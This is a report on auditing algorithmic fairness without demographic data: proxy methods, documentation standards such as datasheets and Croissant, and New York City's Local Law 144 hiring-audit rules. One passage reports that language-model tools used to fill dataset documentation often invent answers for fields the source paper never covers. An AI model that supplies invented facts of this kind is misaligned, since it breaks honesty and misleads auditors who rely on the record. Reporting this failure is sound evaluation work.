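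Suppose a population is 20% Black and 80% white, and that 0.3% of Black people and 0.05% of white people have a certain surname. Someone with that surname has a 60% chance of being Black, because Black people with the surname make up 0.06% of the population (0.2 × 0.003) and white people with it make up 0.04% (0.8 × 0.0005). If the person also lives in a district that is home to 0.1% of Black people and 0.05% of white people, the chance rises to 75%.

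The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is doubtful for a category such as "Asian", which includes people with Korean and Vietnamese surnames who may live in different districts. In addition, the census figures describe residents, who may differ from the applicants in the audit.

US regulators used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. The case was controversial, partly because such methods tended to overestimate disparities when researchers tested them on mortgage data, where lenders record race.

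Chen and Kallus's team explained why. The usual approach, hard classification, assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, and drops anyone below the threshold for every group. The team's example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. With a threshold of 50%, the auditor counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B.

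If a lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. The auditor sees approval rates of 100% and 0%. Counting the 30 approved people from group B as members of A raises A's rate, and counting the 30 rejected people from group A as members of B lowers B's rate.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead, which drops nobody. Each person in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The table compares the two methods for this lender, a second lender from the same paper and an invented third one.

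| Lender's approvals | True gap | Hard classification | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer neighbourhood, nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poorer: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Richer: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poorer: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Weighting gives the exact disparity when people in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their race. The third lender favours group A within each neighbourhood. Weighting misses this because it gives both groups the neighbourhood's average approval rate, so it understates the disparity for the kind of lender an auditor most wants to catch. On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that hard classification generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly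 with the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it. The true disparity will often lie between the two estimates, but both can be too high, as they are for the second lender.

### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou consider an auditor who has one dataset with decisions and proxies for race, and another with the proxies and race. Neither dataset records race and decisions together, so different true gaps in decisions between racial groups can produce exactly the same data. They prove that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, no method can recover the true gap from proxies, so they calculate every gap that the two datasets allow.

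In a neighbourhood where a share p of the people belong to group A and the lender approves a share r, the share who are both in group A and approved lies between max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r). In the richer neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 people belong to group A and the third lender approved 77 people, so it approved between 47 and 70 people from group A. In the poorer neighbourhood, it approved between 0 and 23. Across both neighbourhoods, the gap could therefore be anything from 6 points in favour of B to 86 points in favour of A. For the first lender, the gap must be 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood received the same decision.

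Better proxies give narrower ranges. If group A made up 95% of one neighbourhood and 5% of the other, and the lender approved the same numbers of people, the gap would have to be between 44 and 64 points. An auditor could then report a large disparity without knowing anyone's race. Assumptions can also narrow the range, such as the assumption that approval rates within a group change only gradually between similar places. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to mortgage lending and to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and both stronger proxies and extra assumptions narrowed the ranges.

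If the range is very wide, an auditor cannot answer the question with those proxies, and a single BISG estimate would not show this. The range doesn't include sampling error, so the auditor has to add it.

### Combining separate datasets

A bank that wants to audit its own model may know each applicant's savings and occupation but not their ethnicity. Census tables show how ethnicity relates to occupation but do not cover savings. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) connects the two sources through the variable they share, here occupation.

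The two sources don't record how savings differ between ethnic groups within each occupation. An auditor can assume an answer, for example that savings and ethnicity are unrelated among people in the same occupation, and calculate a single estimate of the disparity. Alternatively, the auditor can use a computer to list the possible combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, run the bank's model on each, and report the smallest, largest and average disparity.

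Ramineni and colleagues tested the second option in 25,000 simulated cases where they knew the true disparity. In most cases, they made the two sources disagree slightly, as real datasets do. The range always contained the true disparity. The average had a mean error of only −0.2 percentage points in the difference between selection rates, but the errors in individual cases had a spread of about 15 points, larger than most disparities an auditor would look for.

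The ranges always contained the true value, but this is guaranteed when the two sources agree, because the ranges cover all the possible combinations. How useful the method is depends on how narrow the ranges are. The experiments also used only three variables with two values each. A real lending model might use dozens of variables, and the computation grows exponentially with their number.

### Hiding the labels on purpose

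Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested what happens when an auditor loses group labels that the dataset originally included. The data came from US census surveys, and the four tasks included predicting a person's income and employment. Each audit compared five ways of training a model, including ordinary training and separate decision thresholds for each group, and recommended one by a fixed rule.

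Tomar ran 560 audits with complete labels, combining the four tasks with 28 ways of splitting the data and five random seeds (numbers that control the random steps). He then repeated each audit with labels hidden in ten ways. Seven of these hid labels at random and kept between 0% and 80% of them. In the other three, the largest combination of race and sex kept 50%, 20% or 10% of its labels, and every other group kept a quarter as many. He applied four selection rules to each of the 5,600 audits with hidden labels, which gave 22,400 comparisons.

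| Labels available | How often the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 33.0% |
| 20% | 40.7% |
| 10% | 43.4% |
| None | 60.2% |
| All ten settings together | 37.3% |
| All labels, but a different random seed | 53.8% |

The recommendation changed in 37.3% of the comparisons with hidden labels, but in 53.8% of the comparisons between two reruns with every label present. Tomar therefore concludes that an ordinary rerun affects the result more than missing labels do. Someone who saw only the 37.3% figure might blame missing labels for changes that would often have happened anyway.

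The exception is the setting with no group labels. Without them, two of the five methods produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. The rule broke ties between identical models alphabetically, and Tomar counted a new name as a new recommendation. When he counted identical models as one, the rate fell from 60.2% to 43.7%.

Tomar acknowledges that the two sides of the comparison differ slightly, because the audits with hidden labels used the same rows of data as the original, while the reruns also drew different rows. A rerun on the same rows would probably have changed the recommendation in fewer than 53.8% of cases, and some of the settings with hidden labels might then have come out worse than the reruns. So the experiment supports only the claim that hiding these labels changed the recommendation less often than repeating the whole audit on newly drawn data.

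A bigger limit is that Tomar hid group labels only from the methods for training and adjusting the models, and kept every label for measuring disparities and choosing between the methods. An employer with 85 million applicants whose groups are unknown has no complete set of labels, so the experiment cannot show how far the employer's reported impact ratios are from the true ones. Tomar also did not test labels that were missing in a way that depended on people's outcomes, which was the problem that made the survey of job applicants so misleading.

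Even with perfect labels, an auditor would recommend a different method after 53.8% of reruns, which is a problem in itself. Many of the differences between methods were small, though. When Tomar required the winning method to lead by at least one percentage point, only 18.1% of the comparisons with hidden labels still showed a change.

### Should organisations collect the data?

Gerchick and colleagues argue for collecting group data because people can't correct a disparity they can't measure. The workarounds support this argument, because proxies for group can double the measured gap or hide part of it, and ranges that reflect the uncertainty about people's groups are often too wide to use. Restricting collection also doesn't prevent discrimination through variables that correlate with group.

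Opponents of collecting group data worry that a hiring manager who can see an applicant's race could discriminate more easily, and that a stolen or repurposed file could expose people's ethnicity, religion or disability. EU data protection law restricts the collection of such data, although it allows some processing to detect bias. Inferring race does not avoid the privacy problem, because it attaches a probable race to people who may have chosen not to state one.

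McCormack and Schwarz complain that employers can't measure disparities without data on applicants' groups, but they also support a New York State bill that would require companies to get informed, affirmative consent before collecting personal information. Consent protects applicants, but some will refuse and their data will be missing. Those who refuse may be the people the system treats worst.

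Tomar argues instead that missing labels matter less than publishing results without the context needed to interpret them. Organisations can report the nine items he wants in every audit without collecting more demographic data. That is a good reason to report them, but his experiment kept all its evaluation labels, so it is weak evidence against collecting more labels.

The two sides disagree less if collecting demographic data is kept separate from using it to make decisions. US credit rules already separate the two when lenders invite voluntary answers. Eightfold reports that its model does not receive demographic data and that the company uses the data only afterwards, to compare scores. An outside body could also hold the answers so that decision-makers never see them. Chen and colleagues mention encrypted methods that would let an auditor calculate disparities without reading individual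 labels, but considered secure versions unavailable at the time.

An auditor may also need far fewer answers than an employer might collect. In the survey example, 4,400 applicants did not reply. The auditor could pick 440 of them at random and make a serious effort to reach them, with payment and a clear promise about how the data will be used. If all of them answered, about 120 would be Black, and the screen would have selected about 16 of those. Counting each of these people ten times and adding them to the original replies gives 400 selected out of 2,000 Black applicants, or 20%, which is the true rate. An estimate made this way would typically be within about two points of the true rate. The other 3,960 people would never have to state their race. If half of the 440 refused, the auditor would again have to guess about them, and they would probably include the people most reluctant to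 answer.

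## Does dataset documentation give auditors what they need?

Most readers of a fairness audit, and often the auditors themselves, did not collect its data. They rely on documentation to learn how many people each group contains, where the recorded outcomes came from and which records were removed. Without it, a reader who sees an impact ratio of 0.84 for women cannot tell whether it describes the applicants who will be screened or only those whose records remained after data cleaning.

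### The main formats

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the Gender Shades audit, and six colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer more than fifty questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what people should use it for. One question is whether the dataset identifies "any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)". If it does, the creators should explain how and describe "their respective distributions within the dataset". Another question, reprinted in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024), is whether the data contain every possible instance or only a "sample (not necessarily random)" from a larger set.

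*Data Cards* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, introduced a format for documenting datasets. Google's guide tells creators to describe the most "important and objective manifestations of bias, skews, and imbalances". It warns that a dataset can be "unrepresentative of society, or your target population", but leaves creators to decide which figures to give.

**Dataset Nutrition Labels.** In the original version, *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), software generates some parts, such as charts of pairs of variables, and people write the rest. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), readers select an intended use and see relevant warnings. The label comes closest to giving subgroup counts, but charts of two variables at a time can miss disparities that involve three. In the earlier example, a screen selected equal shares of each sex and race but few Black women. Charts of sex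 against race, sex against selection and race against selection would not have shown this disparity.

**Croissant** is a format for dataset descriptions that software can read and search. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extended it with fields based on earlier documentation formats. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists the 30 fields of the current version, which cover known biases, sensitive attributes, missing data and the demographics of the people who labelled the data. None is for the number of people in each group. More than 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, and NeurIPS has made the responsible-AI fields mandatory for dataset papers in 2026.

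The table compares datasheets and Croissant with what an auditor needs.

| An auditor needs | Datasheet | Croissant | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each intersectional subgroup, by outcome | Distribution of each subpopulation | No field | Combinations of attributes, and outcomes within them |
| Target population | Whether the data are a sample of a larger set | Free text on intended uses | The people the system will judge, and their group shares |
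| Source of the recorded outcomes | Free text on labelling | Free text on labelling methods and labellers | Whether errors differ between groups |
| Processing steps | Free text on cleaning and preprocessing | Separate fields for cleaning, later changes and filled-in values | How many people each step removed from each group |
| People with no recorded group | Free text on missing information | Free text on missing data | Whether the share differs between selected and rejected people |

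Creators can fill in every part of a datasheet and still leave out the figure an auditor needs most, the size of each intersectional group. If the datasheet for the hiring data says only that 40% of the 10,000 applicants are women, 12% are Black and 9% are over 50, the number of Black women over 50 could be anywhere from 0 to 900.

### Opacity and documentation sparsity

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Alessandro Fabris and three colleagues distinguish opacity, the poor documentation of a single dataset, from documentation sparsity, in which the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. The Adult census data are partly opaque because they include a column named "fnlwgt" whose precise meaning is unclear. Documentation sparsity affected the creators of BUPT Faces, who presented it as only the second face image dataset with race labels, although at least four others existed.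 Opacity and sparsity together make up a field's "documentation debt", a term earlier researchers coined for training datasets too large to document after the fact.

The German Credit dataset shows how documentation sparsity can undermine a fairness result. Researchers have often used it to compare how models treat male and female borrowers, taking sex from a column that combines it with marital status. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the published key to the column's codes was wrong. One code covers both single men and women who are not single, so the column can't be used to separate men from women. Yet of the 22 papers using German Credit that Simson and colleagues reviewed, 10 reported extracting sex or gender from it. Any "gender gap" in those papers is a difference between two groups that do not correspond to men and women.

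Fabris and colleagues treat this as documentation sparsity, because the correction was available and researchers overlooked it. For papers published before 2019, opacity is a better description, since the only available key was the official one, which was wrong. Someone has to investigate the dataset to fix opacity, as Grömping did, whereas fixing sparsity means putting the findings where people download the data.

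Fabris and colleagues tried to reduce the documentation debt by writing short "data briefs" for 226 datasets. Each brief covers the dataset's purpose, its sensitive features and how its creators produced the labels. They contacted creators and other experts, 79 of whom sent feedback. For Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three most used datasets, they wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels.

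Information can also be scattered within a dataset's own documentation. For *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), the researchers had to piece together tables to work out how much data several resources contained in each language. They recommend that dataset creators report the size, source and format of the data for each language by default.

### What fairness researchers leave out

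Users of a dataset also have to document what they did with it. Simson and colleagues examined 262 prediction experiments in fairness papers, including appendices and any code they could find:

| Information | Experiments where it was unclear |
|---|---|
| The outcome the model predicted | 41 (16%) |
| The protected attributes | 23 (9%) |
| The features the model used | 132 (50%) |

For 34 of the 132 experiments with unclear features, someone who knew the dataset could have made a reasonable guess. For the other 98, there was too little information to guess. Code was available for only 108 (39%) of a slightly larger set of 280 dataset uses. Simson and colleagues didn't count code that failed to reproduce a paper's analyses, such as code for a new method released without the experiments.

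When it is unclear which outcome a model predicts, a fairness result can be impossible to interpret. In the COMPAS data, for instance, a model can predict any new offence or only a violent one, and the two have different base rates. Standard code for loading and cleaning datasets, such as FairGround's, would remove some of this ambiguity.

A dataset's name is not always enough to identify the data a paper used. Bank Marketing, a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records, is available from its source in four versions. The nine papers in the review used two of them, one of which has extra columns and slightly fewer phone calls. This is one reason why Simson and colleagues had seven variants of the dataset to compare. When they ranked models by fairness on each variant, the rankings hardly agreed.

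Some of this disagreement reflects how similar the models were. Simson and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten ways of splitting the data. Within a version, the fairest and least fair models differed by about 0.10 on average, so models next to each other in the ranking were typically about 0.01 apart. Small changes in the data can reorder models that close. When they repeated the test with algorithms designed to be fair, those rankings were unstable too.

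Better documentation would not make the seven rankings agree. It would show readers that the papers were answering different questions.

### How much of the documentation people complete

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four online repositories against a list based largely on datasheets. They looked only at each dataset's download page. Very few datasets had more than half of the applicable items documented there.

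Arda and colleagues looked in the opposite place. They counted only what the paper introducing each dataset reported, even if a dataset card held more. The 102 papers that people checked by hand documented an average of 21.7 of Croissant's 30 fields. The two studies used different datasets and defined some items differently, so the comparison is rough:

| Information | On the download page (Rondina and colleagues) | In the paper (Arda and colleagues) |
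|---|---|---|
| Recommended or intended uses | 62% | 100% |
| Cleaning and processing steps | 39% | 94% |
| Known biases | 3% | 74% |
| Period of data collection | 19% | 26% |
| Missing data | 50% | 13% |

Papers describe datasets' processing steps and biases far more often than download pages do. This suggests documentation sparsity, where information about a dataset is scattered across sources, although datasets with their own papers are probably better documented anyway. Few creators report the collection period in either place, which makes it hard for an auditor to judge whether the data still match the target population.

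Neither study measured whether dataset creators gave counts for each subgroup. The closest item on Rondina and colleagues' list was whether the documentation described how far the data identify individuals or subpopulations. Of the 38 datasets about people, only 15% had this description, and 5% had information about consent.

The design of the download page seems to have a large effect on what gets documented. Information about missing values accompanied all 25 datasets on OpenML and 88% of those in the UCI repository, but 12% on Kaggle and none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a repository has a set place for the information. Adding a standard table of counts by group and outcome to a repository might therefore improve documentation more than issuing a guideline that asks creators to describe their subgroups.

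Requiring documentation also helps. NeurIPS made Croissant metadata files compulsory for its dataset papers, and *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports retrieving one for 426 of the 497 papers (86%) in the 2025 dataset track. Auditors can infer little about a file's content from its existence, though, because hosting platforms generate the basic structure automatically from the data.

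Medical imaging datasets have similar gaps. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known datasets against a proposed new standard. They averaged 8% for provenance, which includes who labelled each image and with what tool, and 25% for documentation of quality. These scores partly reflect the scoring method, since one dataset describes its labelling procedure in a published paper instead of in a file that comes with the images.

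### Tools that write the documentation

Software can do some of the documentation work by generating a description from the data files. Croissant Baker lists the files, columns and data types in a dataset without uploading anything, which matters for hospital records. In several tests, its output agreed with reference descriptions 97% to 100% of the time. It processed even very large collections in about half a minute, compared with 15 to 30 minutes per dataset by hand. The user still has to supply the responsible-AI fields.

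The other kind uses a language model to read a dataset's paper and fill in the form. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), an earlier tool of this kind made documentation more complete. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on 88 papers, and the best scored 0.71 out of 1. Systems scored zero for filling in a field that the paper did not cover, and many did badly on such fields because they tended to answer anyway. On the field for missing data, which only 11 of the 88 papers documented, the best system overall scored 0.25.

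When people checked one model's drafts, 43% of the errors they found were incomplete answers and about 10% were invented answers. But an invented statement about bias does more damage in an audit than a blank, because the reader has no reason to investigate further. Arda and colleagues therefore want the dataset's authors to approve each answer in the fields where human checkers often disagreed. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they still can't extract facts that the paper doesn't contain.

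The calculating tools have more potential for auditors. If a file records sex, race, age, decision and outcome, software can count the people in every combination in seconds, without interpretation. It cannot determine who decided the outcomes or whom the system will be used to assess, so people have to write those parts.

### Tomar's nine disclosures

An audit report needs its own documentation, because a reader can have a perfect datasheet and still misread the audit's results. Tomar proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard with nine fields:

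| Field | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The rule for choosing, the accuracy loss it allows and how it breaks ties |
| 3. Equivalence class | Which methods made identical predictions |
| 4. Seed floor | How often the result changes in a rerun with every group label present |
| 5. Realized availability | How many people have group labels and how many do not |
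| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether labels are missing at random, and which groups lack them most |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps between intersectional subgroups, beside each gap by race or sex alone |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any group, beside overall accuracy |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which subgroup fares worst, and how often that changes between reruns |

Tomar's experiments on census data show how these fields prevent misreadings. One method sets a separate decision threshold for each group. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap between races or between sexes, it also widened a gap between intersectional subgroups or made the model less accurate for the worst-off one. The harm was not concentrated on one subgroup, because overall accuracy and the worst group's accuracy both fell by 13.3 percentage points. Without this comparison (field 8), the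 94.2% figure could be misread as severe harm to a particular minority.

The 94.2% figure is also misleading because Tomar's own selection rule would have rejected almost all of these models for losing too much accuracy (field 2). Among the 1.7% of cases the rule allowed, the rate was 61.7%. Rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time (field 4), and the difference between the two rates was within the margin of error.

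Tomar says fields 5, 7 and 8 largely restate what New York City already requires of audits of hiring software. The published results must include impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. The match is close for field 5 and reasonable for field 7, but weak for field 8, because an employer can publish impact ratios without measuring accuracy. Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers fields 3, 4 and 9.

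The standard would add little work, since it needs no extra demographic data and only one rerun of the audit. But Tomar designed it for audits that compare several methods for making a model fairer. An auditor who examines a single hiring screen has no candidate methods to list, so fields 1 to 3 mostly do not apply. Tomar has not yet tested the standard on regulators or other readers. The standard also has no field for the number of people in each group, the confidence intervals, the target population or the source of the recorded outcomes. His experiments used large census samples with known outcomes, where these details matter less than they do for a group of 100 Black women over 50.

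### An example record for the hiring audit

The company in the hiring example could publish the following page with its audit. The page follows a rule from *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time-series datasets. The auditors tagged every entry with the kind of evidence behind it and wrote "unknown" or "undocumented" where the sources gave no answer. They treated a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect.

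| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the screen, unchanged throughout the period | Release log |
| Target population | Everyone who applies in the next 12 months, including at two new sites | Hiring plan |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 applications from the past 12 months, none from the new sites and none from the training data | Company files |
| Processing | Began with 10,640 applications. Removed 410 duplicates (250 from men, 160 from women) and 230 that applicants withdrew (90 men, 140 women) | Calculated |
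| Group labels | Applicants' own answers. 1,400 gave no race, and the screen selected 29% of them, against 30% of the rest. They include 30 women over 50, of whom it selected 12 | Calculated |
| True outcomes | A work test that all 10,000 took. Two people marked it without seeing names. Its audio questions had no captions, so deaf applicants' results are unreliable | Test manual, complaints file |
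| Comparisons | 12, all chosen before anyone saw the results. Intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons | Audit plan |
| Unknown | Why women withdrew more often than men, and who decided not to apply | None |

| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Qualified and selected | Gap in selection rate, in points (95% interval) | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
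| Men | 6,000 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 1,740 | Comparison group for women | |
| Women | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,080 | 960 | 5.0 below men (3.2 to 6.8) | 2.6 points |
| Black women over 50 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 17 | 10.1 below everyone else (2.2 to 18.0) | 11 points |
| Deaf applicants | 30 | Unknown | 8 | Unknown | 3.3 below everyone else (−12.5 to 19.2) | 20 points |

If the company published only the impact ratio for women, readers would see a pass. The record lets them calculate the true positive rates and find the gap between qualified men and women. It also shows that the verdict does not cover the two new sites and that the audit could not establish how the screen treats deaf applicants.

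The record also lets readers challenge the auditor's findings. The gap for Black women over 50 is statistically significant on its own but would not be after a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons. Missing race labels matter less here. If some of the 30 women over 50 who gave no race are Black, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 29%, depending on which ones, but even 29% is below the 30% for everyone else. Readers might also want to know why 3.4% of women withdrew their applications, compared with 1.5% of men.

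The record does not prove that its counts are right. Someone with access to the company's files would have to check the counts, and could use the evidence column to see where to start. Before publishing the record, the company might need to hide the smallest counts to protect people's privacy and give the full version only to a regulator.

### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that people will fill in documentation only to satisfy reviewers, and there is some evidence for this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 descriptions of AI models on Hugging Face. About 60% covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. *SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, quotes an earlier study that found data documentation "largely ad hoc and myopic in nature". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who were selective about which ethical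 issues they wrote down. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a plausible paragraph on bias for any dataset in seconds.

Evidence that documentation changes what people notice is limited. The Data Cards paper describes its evidence, drawn from two case studies, as "qualitative and anecdotal". Karen Boyd's 2021 study has a more encouraging title, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. But readers of an audit need to notice when a subgroup has too few qualified members for a reliable true positive rate, which is different from noticing an ethical issue.

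The best argument for documentation is that it lets other people find mistakes. Simson and colleagues accept that it is not sufficient on its own, citing German Credit as an example. Ten papers wrongly claimed to use sex as a protected attribute in that dataset, but readers could discover the mistake because the papers named the attribute. Readers cannot do the same check for the 9% of experiments in which the protected attributes were unclear.

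Whether documentation gives auditors what they need depends on what the form requires. A creator can answer a question about bias with "the data may contain societal biases", which is true of almost any dataset and so doesn't help an auditor. It is much harder to report the number of qualified Black women over 50 without counting them or lying. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its audit of 16 evaluation resources. It gives one point if the documentation mentions the information and two if readers can inspect it, for example in a data field or a scoring rule. Data Bias Profiles, the three-number summaries that Ceccon and colleagues propose, would also meet the higher standard for anyone who has the data.

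So the objection is strong against long forms that people fill in with prose, and much weaker against a short table of counts. Some prose is unavoidable, because no calculation can show where the outcomes came from, and even specific prose can be wrong. The audit of safety training datasets found two papers whose methods sections contradicted their abstracts' claims about where the data came from. Comparing the two sections could have revealed both errors, but it took an outside audit to find them.

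## What do laws require of audit data, and what has come of it?

Few laws specify what data a fairness audit needs, and those few differ in how they treat small groups. New York City lets auditors skip part of the calculation for any group under 2% of the data. US federal hiring guidelines also use a 2% figure, but as a share of the workforce. The EU's AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" data and gives no figure.

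### New York City's rules

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results. The law requires testing for bias only by sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit of the hiring screen could comply without mentioning deaf applicants or Black women over 50.

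The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the detailed requirements in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York. For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for 23 categories, made up of two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of the two. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown.

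For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each category that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity if the employer selects only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them are men, the selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, and the ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want audits to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

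The city's rules don't require confidence intervals, so an audit can report differences that may be due to chance. One example in the rules has scores for 168 people, an average of 12 for each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. Ten of the 14 groups have impact ratios below 0.8. The lowest is 0.33, for Asian women, with three out of 12 scoring above the median. But if the tool treated every group alike, differences at least this large would occur by chance about half the time.

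### The 2% option

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a dataset of one million people, the auditor may therefore omit the ratio for a group of 19,000. If the tool selected 30% of them, the 95% interval for their selection rate would extend only about 0.7 points either way. In a dataset of 500, the auditor must calculate the ratio for a group of ten, because ten is exactly 2%. If the tool selected three of the ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 61%.

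The auditor must still publish the number of people in the omitted category, their selection rate and the reason for the omission. Anyone can then calculate the missing ratio. If the tool selected 24% of the 19,000 people in the omitted category and 32% of the most selected group, the ratio is 0.75. Omitting a category therefore conceals little information if auditors follow the whole rule, but DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), does not mention these disclosures in its answer on exclusions.

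The omission is also voluntary. Another of the city's examples includes 17 Native American women, who make up under 1% of the data. The tool selected seven of them, giving an impact ratio of 0.79, the only ratio below four-fifths among the 14 combinations. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

Leaving out a small group can change the ratios of larger ones, since each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool selects 50% of a small group and 36% and 30% of two larger ones. The larger groups' ratios are 0.72 and 0.60 with the small group included, and 1.00 and 0.83 without it. Auditors have differed on which group to use as the comparison. In 54% of the published audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the comparison group has the highest selection rate.

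### Pooled data and test data

An employer with few applicants can rely on an audit that combines data from several employers using the same tool. The employer must have contributed its own data, unless it is using the tool for the first time. DCWP does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling employers' data makes estimates more precise but can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose an employer selects 30% of its 1,000 male applicants and 15% of its 1,000 female applicants, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5. The other employers in the pool have 49,000 male and 49,000 female applicants in total and select 30% of each. The combined rates are 30% for men and 29.7% for women, so every employer in the pool, including the first, can post a ratio of 0.99.

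If employers' use of the tool has produced too little data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, meaning data from any other source. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, saying it wants to allow flexibility while good practice develops in a fast-moving field. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

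Auditors may not infer people's race or sex, so they cannot use the methods based on surnames and addresses that US regulators have used in lending. An employer that has never asked applicants for this information must use other employers' data or test data.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used real hiring data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest. Some of the test data could not have revealed a disparity. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which tends to give all groups similar scores whatever the hiring tool does.

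Pooling seems to have made some reports nearly interchangeable. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the employer used the tool for.

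Auditors most often left out two categories, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found a similar gap. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, 20% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that study collected had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2024), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit company Eticas argue that the city should abolish the 2% option. They say that auditors justify omissions by claiming the groups are too small for meaningful analysis. By their census figures, six of the 14 combinations of sex and race in the city's rules each make up less than 2% of New York's population, and together they include about 253,000 people. An audit whose applicants matched the city's population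 in sex and race could omit the ratios for all six groups, even if it covered millions of applicants.

They also want audits to use only the past 12 months of data from hiring in New York. This would make the data more representative of the people the law protects, but it would shrink the groups that are already small. If the city adopted both proposals, auditors would publish more ratios, and many of the new ones would be very unreliable unless the city also required intervals.

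In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Both results can hold because an audit with 23 ratios can easily include a low one. All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' study came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This could reflect real disparities or the smaller size of those groups, and it is unclear which without confidence intervals.

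### Why so few employers post audits

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 of the required notices to applicants about these tools. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

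The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* that employers are not covered as long as managers play the predominant role in decisions. It adds that proposed state laws would close this gap. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer has broken the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply or uses no such tool. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this uncertainty.

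An employer may also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. Researchers cited by Consumer Reports suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to break the posting rule than to publish evidence that applicants could use in a discrimination lawsuit. If so, the published audits are an unrepresentative sample of the tools in use, and the 96% figure is weak evidence about the rest.

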